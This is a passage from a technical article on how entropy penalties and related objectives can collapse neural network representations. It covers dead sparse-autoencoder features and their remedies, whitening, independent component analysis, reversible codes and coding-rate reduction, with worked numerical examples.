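Sparse autoencoders have the same problem on a larger scale. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of features died if they did nothing to prevent it, which made the reconstructions substantially worse. Their autoencoders keep only the k largest activations instead of using a sparsity penalty, so a feature that is never in the top k gets no gradient.

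Dead units can be slow to recover without help. *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* (2026) reports that an L1 penalty left 90.6% of units dead on Shapes3D, a dataset of simple object images. In its recovery tests on the same dataset, only about 3% came back, and about 60% of units were still dead after 150 epochs.

The number of features counted as dead depends on how long a feature must go without firing to qualify. Gao and colleagues set the threshold at 10 million tokens, ten times as long as Cetin and colleagues. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test on synthetic data, reports that many features counted as dead still fired occasionally, and interprets this as a sign that training had settled into a poor solution.

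### Resampling

Bricken and colleagues restart dead features on inputs that the autoencoder reconstructs badly:

1. At training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000, find the features that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead feature, draw one of these inputs, with a probability proportional to the square of its loss.
4. Scale that input to length one and use it as the feature's decoder vector.
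5. Point the encoder vector in the same direction, with a fifth of the average length of the live features' encoder vectors, and set its bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimizer's running averages for these weights.

The short encoder vector makes the feature fire only weakly at first, so it disturbs the others less. The method lowered the loss and worked better than random reinitialization, but it caused sudden jumps in the loss.

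The evidence that resampled features are interpretable is indirect. In many runs, the features formed two clusters, one firing on roughly one token in 100,000 and the other on one in 10 million. Almost all features in the more active cluster were interpretable and almost none in the other were, though Bricken and colleagues call this anecdotal. Resampling increased the number of features in the more active cluster, but the researchers did not score the resampled features separately.

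The features in the other cluster point in nearly the same direction because they were all pushed towards silence, according to a later update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes interpretability research. The encoder's input had a constant part. Whenever the gradient favoured a smaller activation, training lowered the feature's bias and also turned its encoder weights against that constant.

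Resampling may be unnecessary if the sparsity penalty is introduced gradually. In another update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, the penalty rises from zero over the first 5% of training, and fewer than 1% of features are dead at the end.

### Auxiliary losses

Gao and colleagues give dead features a separate job. They take the error e = x − x̂ that the live features leave, let the 512 dead features with the largest activations produce a reconstruction ê of that error, and add

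α‖e − ê‖²

to the loss, usually with α = 1/32. Dead features now get a gradient towards whatever the autoencoder is missing. Together with an encoder that starts as the transpose of the decoder, this left only 7% of features dead in an autoencoder with 16 million features. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical text search, the auxiliary loss cut the number of dead features from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216.

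The method can fail for the same reason that ReLU units die. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) points out that if the auxiliary path also uses ReLU, a feature whose input is always negative contributes nothing to ê and gets no gradient. In a synthetic test, letting a small fraction of each negative value through restored the gradient, so the features could change again, but the test did not show that they learn anything.

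Gao and colleagues tested feature quality for whole autoencoders, not separately for revived features. A study of attention outputs gives reason to doubt that revived features do much.

### Low-rank attention outputs

In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors that attention layers add to the residual stream have an effective rank of about 60% of their dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. They traced much of the lower rank to the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads.

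Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs also had far more dead features. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose vectors have 4,096 dimensions, with 32,768 features and 64 active per token:

| Layer | Effective rank, attention output | Dead features | Effective rank, residual stream | Dead features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 75.7% | 3,664 | 0.06% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 54.7% | 3,611 | 8.0% |
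| 23 | 2,654 | 56.7% | 3,634 | 0.09% |

Rank can't fully explain why features die. With 32 active features per token, 45.7% of features died in layer 15's residual stream and 0.26% in layer 23's, although the effective ranks are almost the same. Wang and colleagues describe the correlation as strong but leave the causal mechanism open.

Their remedy tests one possible mechanism. A feature that starts in a random direction may point mostly where the activations hardly vary, and then it rarely makes the top k. Subspace initialization avoids this:

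1. Subtract the average activation and find the principal directions.
2. Keep the largest 768 of the 4,096.
3. Project the random starting vectors of the decoder onto these directions.
4. Start the encoder as the transpose of the decoder.

Training can then move the features anywhere. Choosing a random subspace instead made the results worse, which supports the idea that the match with the activations matters.

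| Layer | Method | Dead features out of 32,768 | Normalized reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | none | 25,836 | 0.329 |
| 7 | auxiliary loss | 98 | 0.298 |
| 7 | subspace initialization | 5,308 | 0.289 |
| 15 | none | 16,144 | 0.334 |
| 15 | auxiliary loss | 55 | 0.322 |
| 15 | subspace initialization | 4 | 0.317 |

In layer 7, subspace initialization left thousands more dead features than the auxiliary loss but reconstructed the activations better. The same happened in very large autoencoders. Wang and colleagues conclude that the features the auxiliary loss revives contribute little to reconstruction.

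With a million features, subspace initialization was not enough without also switching the optimizer from Adam to SparseAdam. Adam uses running averages of past gradients, so it keeps moving a feature's weights for a while after the feature goes silent. When the feature fires again after a long silence, the first step is about three times the usual size with common settings. SparseAdam updates the averages and the weights only when the feature is active. Subspace initialization and SparseAdam together reduced dead features from 87% to below 1%.

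Subspace initialization is also the only remedy whose features were directly tested for interpretability. In a blinded comparison of 50 features per method, 31 features had a clear pattern with at most two exceptions when the autoencoder used subspace initialization, and 30 did without it. The additional live features therefore seem about as interpretable as the others, though samples of this size could miss a difference of 15 percentage points. Wang and colleagues did not include the auxiliary loss in this comparison.

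If an entropy penalty squeezes a layer into fewer directions, a sparse autoencoder trained on that layer may end up with fewer live features just because more of them were poorly initialized. The network would then appear to have fewer concepts.

### Target frequencies

One can also directly control how often each unit fires. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) records a unit's inputs over a buffer of data and shifts its bias until the unit fires at a target frequency. It divides the units into groups with different targets because some concepts are rarer than others.

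Fixing how often each unit is on rules out dead and always-on units, but a unit with random weights can reach any target frequency with the right bias, so the frequency alone is no evidence that the unit represents anything meaningful. It also leaves an entropy penalty with little effect. If each on/off unit has a fixed probability p of being on, its entropy H(p) is fixed too, so the network can't lower the sum of these entropies by silencing units or by finding a simpler representation.

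## Fixing scale and dimension, and what entropy minimization then finds

Most of the degenerate solutions described so far change how large the activations are or how they spread over directions. Constraining a layer's variances and covariances partly or fully prevents these changes. The strongest such constraint, whitening, gives the layer unit variance in every direction and no correlations. Under this constraint, a linear map that minimizes the sum of its outputs' entropies can separate a mixture of independent signals. This result doesn't carry over to deep networks, because they can also change the shape of the distribution.

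### Four constraints

| Constraint | Formula | Blocks | Leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average power | average of ‖Z‖² = P | shrinking the whole layer | squeezing into one direction, constant activations |
| Unit variance | Var(Zᵢ) = 1 for every unit | silent and constant units | units that are near copies of each other |
| Decorrelation | Cov(Zᵢ, Zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j | near copies, if the variances are fixed | shrinking, silent units |
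| Whitening | Cov(Z) = I | all of the above | rotations, changes in the shape of the distribution |

Fixing a layer's power stops the layer from shrinking as a whole, but one unit can still shrink if another grows. Fixing each unit's power separately prevents this, but a unit can still meet the constraint with a constant output, since a unit that always outputs 1 has the same average square as one that alternates between 1 and −1.

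Fixing each unit's variance at 1 rules out constant outputs, but it still allows the near copies described earlier, which lowered the joint entropy of two Gaussian units from 4.09 bits to −0.39 without changing their variances. A rare large activation can also supply most of the variance. Suppose a unit outputs 2, 2, −2 and −2 for four inputs and 100 for a fifth. Scaling the unit to variance 1 shrinks the gap between the 2s and the −2s from 4 to 0.1.

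Decorrelation alone does little to prevent degenerate solutions. A silent unit has zero covariance with every other unit, and dividing a layer's activations by 10 makes all its covariances 100 times smaller. Decorrelation also removes only linear relationships, so two on/off units can still completely determine a third, as in the earlier example.

Whitening combines decorrelation with unit variance. If C is the covariance matrix, the whitened activations are

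Z_w = C^(−1/2) (Z − average of Z)

In the four-input example, whitening turns (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) into (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Every direction then has the same share of the variance, so the spectral entropy is 1 bit, its maximum. The spectral entropy of a whitened d-dimensional layer is always log₂ d, so a penalty on it has no effect.

Whitening also prevents a penalty from silencing units that the task doesn't need, which is one of its intended effects. Because K distinct vectors vary in at most K − 1 directions, a whitened layer with d units must produce at least d + 1 distinct vectors. Getting fewer concepts than that requires a narrower layer.

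### Power normalization and a log-determinant

Erdogan, Pehlevan and Erdogan (2025), in *Error Broadcast and Decorrelation as a Potential Artificial and Natural Learning Mechanism*, encountered activation collapse without using an entropy penalty. They send the output error directly to each layer, rather than passing it backwards layer by layer as in backpropagation, and adjust the layer's weights until its activations no longer correlate with the error. They do this because the error of the best possible estimator is uncorrelated with every function of the input. But the correlation also disappears if the layer's activations all become zero, however large the errors are.

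To prevent this, they add two terms for each layer. The first is a penalty on power:

J_P = Σᵢ (average of Zᵢ² over the batch − P)²

The second is

J_E = ½ ln det(R + εI)

where R is a running average of the matrix of products ZᵢZⱼ, and ε is a small constant. Training minimizes J_P and maximizes J_E. For Gaussian activations with an average of zero, J_E is the differential entropy apart from a constant and the effect of ε, so it directly opposes a penalty on that entropy.

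The log-determinant grows without limit as activations get larger, which is how the paraphrase encoders described earlier reached a variance of 4,991. The power term prevents this by pushing each unit's average square towards P, but on its own it would allow units to be copies of one another. Once every unit has an average square of P, the determinant is largest when all the off-diagonal entries of R are zero, so together the terms push the layer towards R = P·I.

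For two units with an average square of 1, J_E is 0 if they are uncorrelated and −3.1 nats if their correlation is 0.999. For exact copies, it would be minus infinity without ε, but it is −8.9 nats with ε = 10⁻⁸, which Erdogan and colleagues use in some of their layers. The penalty for an exact copy is therefore finite, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Neither term subtracts the average activation, so this is not quite whitening. With P = 0.25, a unit that always outputs 0.5 satisfies the power term exactly. The log-determinant also allows one such unit if the other units average zero, but it penalizes a second.

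Dead ReLU units are another gap. Both terms register that a unit is dead, but like the task loss, neither can revive it.

The power term adds almost no computation, while the log-determinant requires the inverse of a matrix with as many rows as the layer has units. Erdogan and colleagues also added the log-determinant to direct feedback alignment, a related method that sends errors to the layers through fixed random weights. In a fully connected network on MNIST, this raised the runtime from 3.4 to 7.7 times that of backpropagation. Accuracy went from 98.1% to 98.2% on MNIST and from 52.1% to 52.2% on CIFAR-10. Updating the inverse step by step instead of recomputing it would save time when the batch is much smaller than the layer.

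In convolutional layers, they found the log-determinant too cumbersome to apply to the activations, so they applied it to the weights instead. This gives a weaker guarantee, since weights that point in many directions can still produce correlated activations if their inputs are correlated.

### Penalties and hard constraints

A hard constraint holds for every setting of the weights. For example, if a network divides each unit by its standard deviation before computing the entropy, it can't lower that entropy by shrinking the unit. A penalty only adds to the loss when the constraint is violated, so training can still lead to a violation if it reduces the other loss terms by more than the penalty adds.

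One common penalty is a variance floor:

v(Z) = (1/d) Σⱼ max(0, γ − √(Var(Zⱼ) + ε))

The variance-floor penalty is zero when every unit's standard deviation is at least about γ, and it never exceeds γ. Differential entropy can fall without limit, so in principle collapse gives a lower total loss however large the penalty's weight is.

Finite precision changes this. Take a single Gaussian unit with standard deviation s, an entropy weight of λ = 0.01, a floor weight of 25, γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁴. Shrinking s from 1 to 10⁻³⁸, about the lower limit of ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, lowers the entropy term by only 0.87 and raises the floor term by almost 25. Collapse is now the worse solution, but gradient descent may still end up there. When s is below about 0.002, the entropy term has a larger gradient than the floor term, so s keeps shrinking.

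Lee (2026), in *Vision-Predictor-Action*, analyses the same floor in a small robot controller. One part of the controller predicts the encoder's representation of the next camera image, and a constant encoder makes this prediction perfect. Lee therefore adds the variance floor with weight λ_v and a penalty on squared covariances. A constant encoder has no prediction error and no covariance, so its total loss is

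λ_v (γ − √ε)

Lee shows that collapse is ruled out as the best solution only if another solution has a lower total loss. Some papers instead treat any positive weight as enough to rule it out.

A worst case shows how the condition can fail. Suppose the representation has 256 dimensions and nothing about the next image is predictable. The best predictor then outputs the average, and its squared error equals the total variance. If every dimension has standard deviation s, the loss is

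256 s² + λ_v (1 − √(s² + 0.0001))

for s up to about 1. With λ_v = 1, this is lowest at s = 0, so the constant encoder is the best solution despite the positive weight. With λ_v = 25, the value in Lee's experiments, it is lowest at s ≈ 0.05. The encoder no longer collapses completely, but its standard deviation is a twentieth of the intended floor.

*Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki, 2026) states a theorem that, with any positive weight on a variance floor and a covariance penalty, the collapsed solution is not the best one. The proof assumes that training can bring the other losses close to zero while the variance stays above the floor. The theorem doesn't contradict Lee's condition, which covers the worst case above, because that case violates this assumption.

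They also say their regularizers keep a positive gradient at collapse, but their proofs show only that the regularizers' value is positive there. The gradient of a variance floor is exactly zero when all inputs have the same representation, because a small change to one activation has no first-order effect on the variance. In practice, there are usually small differences between inputs that the floor can amplify.

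In one of their experiments, the regularizer was too weak. They trained a small image model without labels on STL-10, a set of photographs. One loss trained the model to give similar representations to two altered versions of a photograph, and another trained it to predict the representations of hidden patches. The regularizer, SIGReg, pulls the distribution of representations towards a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions, which is a soft form of whitening.

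| Loss for matching the two versions | Regularizer | Effective rank out of 256 | Accuracy of a linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared distance | SIGReg | 9.4 | 49.2% |
| contrastive | SIGReg | 87.5 | 55.0% |
| contrastive | none | 167.7 | 51.6% |
| contrastive | variance floor and covariance penalty | 248.4 | 51.1% |

With the squared distance, the effective rank settled at a low value even though SIGReg was active throughout. Giakoumoglou and colleagues attribute this to an imbalance of gradients, with SIGReg, at a weight of 0.05, too weak to counteract the pull of the squared distance. The contrastive loss also pushes different photographs apart, so it resists collapse by itself. They gave it a weight of 0.1 and the squared distance a weight of 1.0, so the comparison changes the strength of the pull as well as its form.

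A larger weight on SIGReg raised the effective rank but lowered accuracy. The representation closest to full rank, in the last row, wasn't the most accurate. Constraints strong enough to prevent collapse can therefore also reduce accuracy.

### Independent component analysis

Entropy minimization has a clear success under a hard whitening constraint. Shlens (2014), in *A Tutorial on Independent Component Analysis*, introduces it with two microphones that record music and a voice at the same time. Each microphone picks up a different weighted sum of the two sounds. If s holds the sources and x the recordings, then

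x = As

for some unknown invertible matrix A. Independent component analysis (ICA) tries to recover s from x alone, on the assumption that the sources are statistically independent.

Any matrix is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation: A = UΣVᵀ. (A rotation here may include a reflection.) If the sources are uncorrelated and have unit variance, the covariance of the recordings is UΣ²Uᵀ. This determines U and Σ but not V, because rotating such sources leaves their covariance unchanged. Whitening the recordings undoes U and Σ, leaving only the rotation Vᵀ unknown.

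*Pen and Paper Exercises in Machine Learning* (2022) gives a shorter argument. Let Ã be the matrix that maps the sources to the whitened recordings. The covariance of the whitened recordings is ÃÃᵀ, and whitening makes it the identity, so Ã is a rotation.

*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes whitening as solving half of the problem. A general matrix for n sources has n² free parameters, while the rotation that remains after whitening has n(n − 1)/2. For 128 sources, whitening reduces the number from 16,384 to 8,128. For two sources, only one angle remains, and correlations can't determine it because the outputs are uncorrelated at every angle.

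Entropy can. For outputs Y₁, …, Y_d,

h(Y₁) + … + h(Y_d) = h(Y) + I(Y₁; …; Y_d)

where the last term measures how far the outputs are from independence. *Signals as Parametric Curves* (2018) points out that a rotation doesn't change the joint entropy h(Y). Lowering the summed entropy therefore lowers the dependence between the outputs by the same amount, and there is no other way to lower it.

Suppose the two sources are uniform with unit variance. Each then ranges from −√3 to √3, and its entropy is ln(2√3) = 1.242 nats. If we mix them by a rotation through an angle θ of at most 45 degrees, each output has an entropy of

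ln(2√3 cos θ) + ½ tan θ

At 45 degrees, each output has a triangular density from −√6 to √6 and an entropy of ½ + ln √6 = 1.396 nats.

| Angle of mixing | Entropy of each output | Sum | Dependence between the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.242 nats | 2.485 nats | 0 nats |
| 15° | 1.342 nats | 2.684 nats | 0.199 nats |
| 30° | 1.387 nats | 2.775 nats | 0.290 nats |
| 45° | 1.396 nats | 2.792 nats | 0.307 nats |

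The joint entropy is 2.485 nats in every row. Minimizing the sum rotates the outputs back until each contains one source, although their order and signs remain arbitrary. The first section describes this rearrangement as a real change of structure. Minimizing a spectral penalty couldn't recover it, because the spectral entropy is 1 bit at every angle.

The separation works because mixtures are closer to Gaussian than their sources. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance, 1.419 nats for unit variance. A variable's negentropy is the difference between this maximum and its entropy. It is 0.177 nats for a separated source and 0.023 nats for a mixture at 45 degrees. *Robust Independent Component Analysis via Minimum Divergence Estimation* (2012) states that minimizing the dependence between the outputs is equivalent to maximizing their summed negentropy.

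Unlike differential entropy, negentropy doesn't change with scale, because shrinking a variable lowers its entropy and the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance by the same amount. So if a loss penalizes each unit's differential entropy and gives equal weight to rewarding the Gaussian entropy at the same variance, the effects of scale cancel and only the incentive to be non-Gaussian remains.

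### Gaussian sources and nonlinear maps

If both sources are Gaussian, no angle is better than another. Two independent Gaussians with unit variance have a circular joint density, so every rotation gives two independent Gaussians with 1.419 nats each. *Signals as Parametric Curves* notes that ICA therefore allows at most one Gaussian source. Nearly Gaussian sources are a problem in practice because the differences in entropy are small and a limited sample may not reveal them.

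ICA also depends on the map being linear. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved in 1999 that there are always infinitely many nonlinear maps that turn a set of variables into independent outputs. So if the map can be nonlinear, we can't tell from independence alone whether the outputs are the original sources.

The two uniform sources show how this works. At 45 degrees, the mixtures are x₁ = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and x₂ = (s₂ − s₁)/√2, and they fill a diamond in which |x₁| + |x₂| is at most √6. For a given x₁, the value of x₂ is evenly spread between −(√6 − |x₁|) and √6 − |x₁|. Dividing by the width removes the dependence on x₁:

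y₂ = √3 x₂ / (√6 − |x₁|)

This is uniform with unit variance whatever x₁ is. If F(x₁) is the share of inputs whose first mixture is below x₁, then

y₁ = √3 (2F(x₁) − 1)

is also uniform with unit variance. The outputs y₁ and y₂ are independent and white, with 1.242 nats each, exactly like the true sources. But y₂ is zero whenever the two sources are equal, and y₁ depends only on their sum. Each output still mixes the sources, and no measure based on the distribution of the outputs can detect it.

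### Minimum entropy deconvolution

Geophysicists had met a related difficulty decades earlier. They send a pulse of sound into the ground and record the echoes from the boundaries between layers of rock. Because the pulse lasts for some time, the echoes overlap. In 1978 Ralph Wiggins proposed minimum entropy deconvolution, which looks for a filter that turns the recording into a few sharp spikes. It maximizes

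V = Σ yₜ⁴ / (Σ yₜ²)²

where yₜ is the filter's output at time t. Multiplying the output by a constant doesn't change V, so the filter gains nothing by shrinking it. If pₜ is the share of the total energy at time t, then V = Σ pₜ², and −log V is a kind of entropy of these shares. It is lowest when a single moment has all the energy.

David Donoho explained in 1981 why such methods can work. A weighted sum of independent, identically distributed values is closer to Gaussian than the values themselves, so making the output less Gaussian tends to undo the overlap. As in ICA, this doesn't work if the original values are Gaussian.

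However, V also has a trivial maximum. An output with k equal spikes has V = 1/k, so one spike always scores higher than several, even when there really are several boundaries. Suppose the true echoes are (1, 0.5), for which V is 0.68. The filter (1, −0.5, 0.25) turns them into (1, 0, 0, 0.125), which raises V to 0.97 but nearly erases the second boundary.

This matters more when the filter is long relative to the recording, because the filter then has enough freedom to merge all the echoes into one spike. If the recording is long and the filter is short, the best the filter can do is remove the pulse.

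### A deep network under the same constraint

When a linear map acts on fixed data, whitening the outputs determines their joint entropy, which sets a lower limit on the sum of their individual entropies. A deep nonlinear network has far more freedom because it can also lower the joint entropy by changing the shape of the distribution.

A unit's activations can lie in two narrow clusters, around −1 and 1, with half of the inputs in each. The variance is then about 1 however narrow the clusters are, but the differential entropy falls without limit as they narrow. If each cluster is uniform with a width of 0.001, the entropy is ln 0.002, or −6.2 nats, compared with 1.242 nats for a separated uniform source. The network can produce such clusters with a steep increasing function, which keeps all inputs distinct. This is the same loophole as shrinking, applied inside each cluster, and fixed-size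 noise that reaches the later layers closes it in the same way.

The clusters also don't have to correspond to the sources. In the example with two uniform sources, one network could split the inputs by the signs of s₁ and s₂, and another by the signs of the mixtures x₁ and x₂. Both can satisfy the whitening constraint exactly and reach the same summed entropy, so the objective doesn't favour the split based on the sources.

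Minimizing Shannon or binned entropy can again produce the single-spike solution. Suppose a whitened layer has 128 units and there are 1,000 inputs. Each unit could respond to a different input with an activation of 31.6 and to the other 999 with −0.03. Every unit then has a variance of 1, and the correlation between any two is −0.001, which a tiny adjustment removes. Before that adjustment, the units' entropies add up to only 1.5 bits, compared with 128 bits if each unit divided the inputs in half. The layer gives 872 of the 1,000 inputs the same representation. Training on a task that requires distinguishing those inputs would discourage this, but the whitening constraint doesn't.

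One can avoid these solutions by not training the network's weights on the entropy term. After ordinary training, one freezes the network, whitens the activations of one layer, and trains only a rotation to minimize the summed entropy. A rotation can't create clusters or discard information. It recovers the sources if the activations are linear mixtures of independent sources, at most one of the sources is Gaussian, and there are no more sources than units. But the concepts people look for are often not independent, such as an object's size and weight. The rotation then still finds the least dependent directions it can, but these need not match the concepts.

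## Requiring the representation to keep its information

Whitening and similar constraints limit how a layer's activations can spread, but they don't force the layer to give different inputs different representations. The whitened layer in the last example gave 872 of 1,000 inputs the same representation. One can instead specify what information the representation has to preserve, and the strictest requirement is that it preserves all the information in the input.

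### Reversible codes

In *Finding Minimum Entropy Codes*, Barlow, Kaushal and Mitchison (1989) looked for codes that minimize the sum of the units' entropies, but only among reversible codes, from which one can recover the input exactly. They had animal learning in mind. To judge whether an event predicts a reward, an animal has to know how often the event happens anyway. If the units of its sensory code are independent, it can calculate the frequency of any combination from the frequencies of the single units instead of storing a number for every combination.

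*Generalized Independent Component Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (Painsky, Rosset and Feder, 2015) states the problem formally. A layer of n units with A possible values each has Aⁿ possible states. A reversible code is a one-to-one map from these states to themselves. It only renames the states, so the joint entropy can't change. As with rotations after whitening, any drop in the sum of the units' individual entropies is therefore an equal drop in the dependence, or redundancy, between the units.

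Suppose a layer of two on/off units has to represent four symbols:

| Symbol | Probability | Coding 1 | Coding 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8/15 | 00 | 00 |
| B | 4/15 | 11 | 01 |
| C | 2/15 | 01 | 10 |
| D | 1/15 | 10 | 11 |

In coding 1, the first unit is on for 1/3 of the inputs and the second for 2/5, so their entropies add up to 0.92 + 0.97 = 1.89 bits. In coding 2, the shares are 1/5 and 1/3, and the sum is 0.72 + 0.92 = 1.64 bits. The joint entropy is 1.64 bits in both codings, so coding 2 has no redundancy. Its units are independent because they are on together for 1/5 × 1/3 = 1/15 of the inputs, which is the frequency of D. If the code didn't have to be reversible, using 00 for every symbol would minimize the sum.

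Each symbol in the table is twice as frequent as the next. Barlow and colleagues showed how to find the best code whenever the frequencies form such a geometric progression. The method is to number the states from zero, starting with the most frequent, and write the numbers in binary. This works because switching on a given bit divides the probability by the same factor, whatever the other bits are. They also showed that the frequencies of keyboard characters in normal text come close to this pattern.

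Finding the best code is NP-hard in general, since n bits allow (2ⁿ)! different codes, but good approximations are easier to find. Painsky and colleagues recoded characters using their frequencies in about 183 million words of the New York Times. The joint entropy was 4.83 bits per character, and the entropies of the eight bits of the standard ASCII code added up to 5.53 bits. Their recoding lowered the sum to 4.85 bits. *Generalized Independent Components Analysis Over Finite Alphabets* (Painsky, 2018) reports that assigning codes in order of frequency also comes very close to the optimum. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* instead trains each unit of a neural network to be hard to predict from the others. This objective discourages dead units, because their output is perfectly predictable.

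### What reversibility doesn't settle

The guarantee depends on the code being discrete. Dividing real-valued activations by 10 is also reversible, and it lowers the sum of their differential entropies. Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, turns the requirement into a penalty by subtracting a multiple w of the change in joint entropy from the sum of the output entropies. For a linear map K with as many outputs as inputs, that change is log₂|det K|. Multiplying n outputs by a therefore changes the objective by

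(1 − w) n log₂|a|

With w = 1, the scale of the activations cancels and only their redundancy affects the objective. Otherwise, the network can improve the objective without limit, by shrinking its activations if w is smaller than 1 or enlarging them if w is larger.

Independent units may also be hard to interpret. The second unit in coding 2 is on for B and D. In the same code for a whole keyboard, the last bit is on for every second character in order of frequency, which is not a meaningful concept. The objective depends only on how frequent the states are, not on which states resemble each other. If all states are equally frequent, every reversible code that uses all the available states has the same sum, so the objective doesn't distinguish between these codes.

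Atick also points out that these codes don't reduce total redundancy. Two on/off units can carry 2 bits, and the four symbols carry 1.64, so 0.36 bits of capacity go unused in either coding. In coding 1, 0.25 bits of this come from dependence between the units and 0.11 from uneven use of each unit. In coding 2, all of it comes from uneven use.

Barlow later decided that this conversion was the valuable part. In *Redundancy reduction revisited*, Barlow (2001) writes that the early work, including his own, overemphasized compression, and that a good code makes hidden regularities explicit. One of his reasons is that the primary visual cortex has around a billion neurons, but only about two million fibres lead from the eyes to the brain. Another is that counting how often each of R inputs occurs takes roughly R units in his simpler model, although log₂ R units are enough to tell the inputs apart.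 When units respond to many inputs, the counts get mixed up. This is also a problem for the summed entropy, which in the earlier example was lower for six shared units than for 64 units with one input each.

Rare events are an exception. Suppose a layer is usually in a resting state, and three different events each occur 1% of the time. Two units can represent the resting state as 00 and the events as 01, 10 and 11, with a summed entropy of 0.283 bits. Three units that each represent one event have a summed entropy of 0.242 bits, almost exactly the joint entropy. Barlow and colleagues proved that extra capacity can lower the summed entropy in some cases, and in this example the three-unit code is also easier to read.

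### Reconstructing the input approximately

A looser requirement is that a decoder can reconstruct the layer's input up to some error. Zemel and Hinton, in *Developing Population Codes By Minimizing Description Length*, trained hidden units to produce a code that has a short description but still allows accurate reconstruction. The units have positions in an imaginary low-dimensional space, where their activations form a bump, and the position of the bump's centre describes the whole pattern. Because the units are highly redundant, a code can have a short description even when the sum of the units' entropies is large.

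In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) consider a decoder necessary to ensure that a learned representation is correct. But the decoder can undo any rescaling of the representation, as in sparse autoencoders, so requiring reconstruction protects against shrinking only if the representation is discrete or contains noise of a fixed size.

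The tolerance also decides which information survives, and it does so by size. Take the four points (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1) as inputs to a layer that produces a discrete code:

| The code preserves | Entropy | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| both coordinates | 2 bits | 0 |
| the first coordinate | 1 bit | 1 |
| the second coordinate | 1 bit | 4 |
| neither | 0 bits | 5 |

If the limit on the error is 2, the lowest-entropy code preserves the first coordinate and is useless for the task if the label depends on the second. This could easily happen in language models. Some of them answered science questions as well as before after researchers removed the 50 directions of greatest variance, which a limit on squared error would have preserved.

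### High total rate, low rate within groups

Another approach keeps the representation as a whole rich and compresses it only within groups of inputs that belong together, such as images of the same class. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations via the Principle of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction*, measure richness by the coding rate, an estimate of how many bits per input it takes to record the activations with error ε. For N inputs and d units it is

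R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / Nε²) ZᵀZ)

If group j has Nⱼ inputs with activations Zⱼ, the average rate within groups is

R_c(Z) = Σ (Nⱼ / 2N) log₂ det(I + (d / Nⱼε²) ZⱼᵀZⱼ)

and training maximizes the rate reduction, ΔR = R(Z) − R_c(Z). This resembles the split into marginal and conditional entropy for discrete codes. A constant representation scores zero because both rates are then the same.

The rate reduction grows with the scale of the activations. Suppose two equally frequent classes have activations (a, 0) and (0, a), and ε² = 0.5.

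| a | R | R_c | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.029 bits | 0.028 bits | 0.0003 bits |
| 1 | 1.58 bits | 1.16 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 10 | 7.65 bits | 4.32 bits | 3.33 bits |
| 100 | 14.29 bits | 7.64 bits | 6.64 bits |

The classes are perfectly separated in every row. Once the activations are large compared with ε, each tenfold enlargement adds log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to the score for every dimension that the whole set has beyond the average class. Without a constraint, the network could raise the score forever by enlarging its activations, just as it could lower an entropy penalty by shrinking them. Yu and colleagues therefore scale every activation vector to length one, or fix the total energy of each class in proportion to its size.

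They prove that, when the energy of each class is fixed and the layer has enough dimensions, the best solution places the classes in perpendicular subspaces. If ε is small enough, each class also fills as many dimensions as it is allowed, with equal variance in all of them except possibly one. An entropy penalty would instead favour a single point per class.

On CIFAR-10, the features of each class spanned more than ten dimensions. When half of the training labels were random, the method reached 84.3% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for ordinary cross-entropy training. With 10% random labels, the difference was only 0.3 points. Yu and colleagues say they don't know why the method is so robust to wrong labels.

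The method has limits as a way of finding concepts. Someone has to supply the groups, or the network has to discover them, which worked less well. In the version without labels, Yu and colleagues treated altered copies of one image as a group, but optimizing ΔR directly stalled, and they had to rescale R to get good clusters. Rotating a layer also doesn't change its coding rates, so the directions within a class have no preferred axes, and individual units need not mean anything. Finally, variation that is only noise can satisfy the preference for many dimensions.

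### The best code for a given task loss

One can also minimize the entropy subject to a limit on the task loss. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy define the information bottleneck in this form, as the smallest I(X;Z) for which I(Y;Z) reaches a required level. Yu's gated alternation of phases roughly enforces such a limit during training.

Suppose the limit is the lowest loss that any network could reach. Two inputs with different distributions over outputs can't share a representation, because the prediction would then be wrong for at least one of them. So the representation has to determine which group an input belongs to, if G groups the inputs by their output distribution. For a discrete representation this gives

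H(Z) = H(G) + H(Z|G) ≥ H(G)

with equality only if Z contains nothing except the group. The lowest-entropy representation that still predicts perfectly therefore groups inputs by output distribution and discards every other distinction. Statisticians call it a minimal sufficient statistic.

With a finite price on entropy, the groups get coarser. Strouse and Schwab show that the solution assigns input x to the group t with the highest value of

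ln q(t) − β D(x, t)

where q(t) is the share of inputs in the group, and D(x, t) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly the group's output distribution fits the input. Suppose β = 10, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, and two groups contain 60% and 10% of the inputs. Since ln 6 = 1.79, an input joins the larger group unless the fit there is worse by more than 0.18 nats. Large groups attract inputs from small ones, so rare distinctions tend to disappear first.

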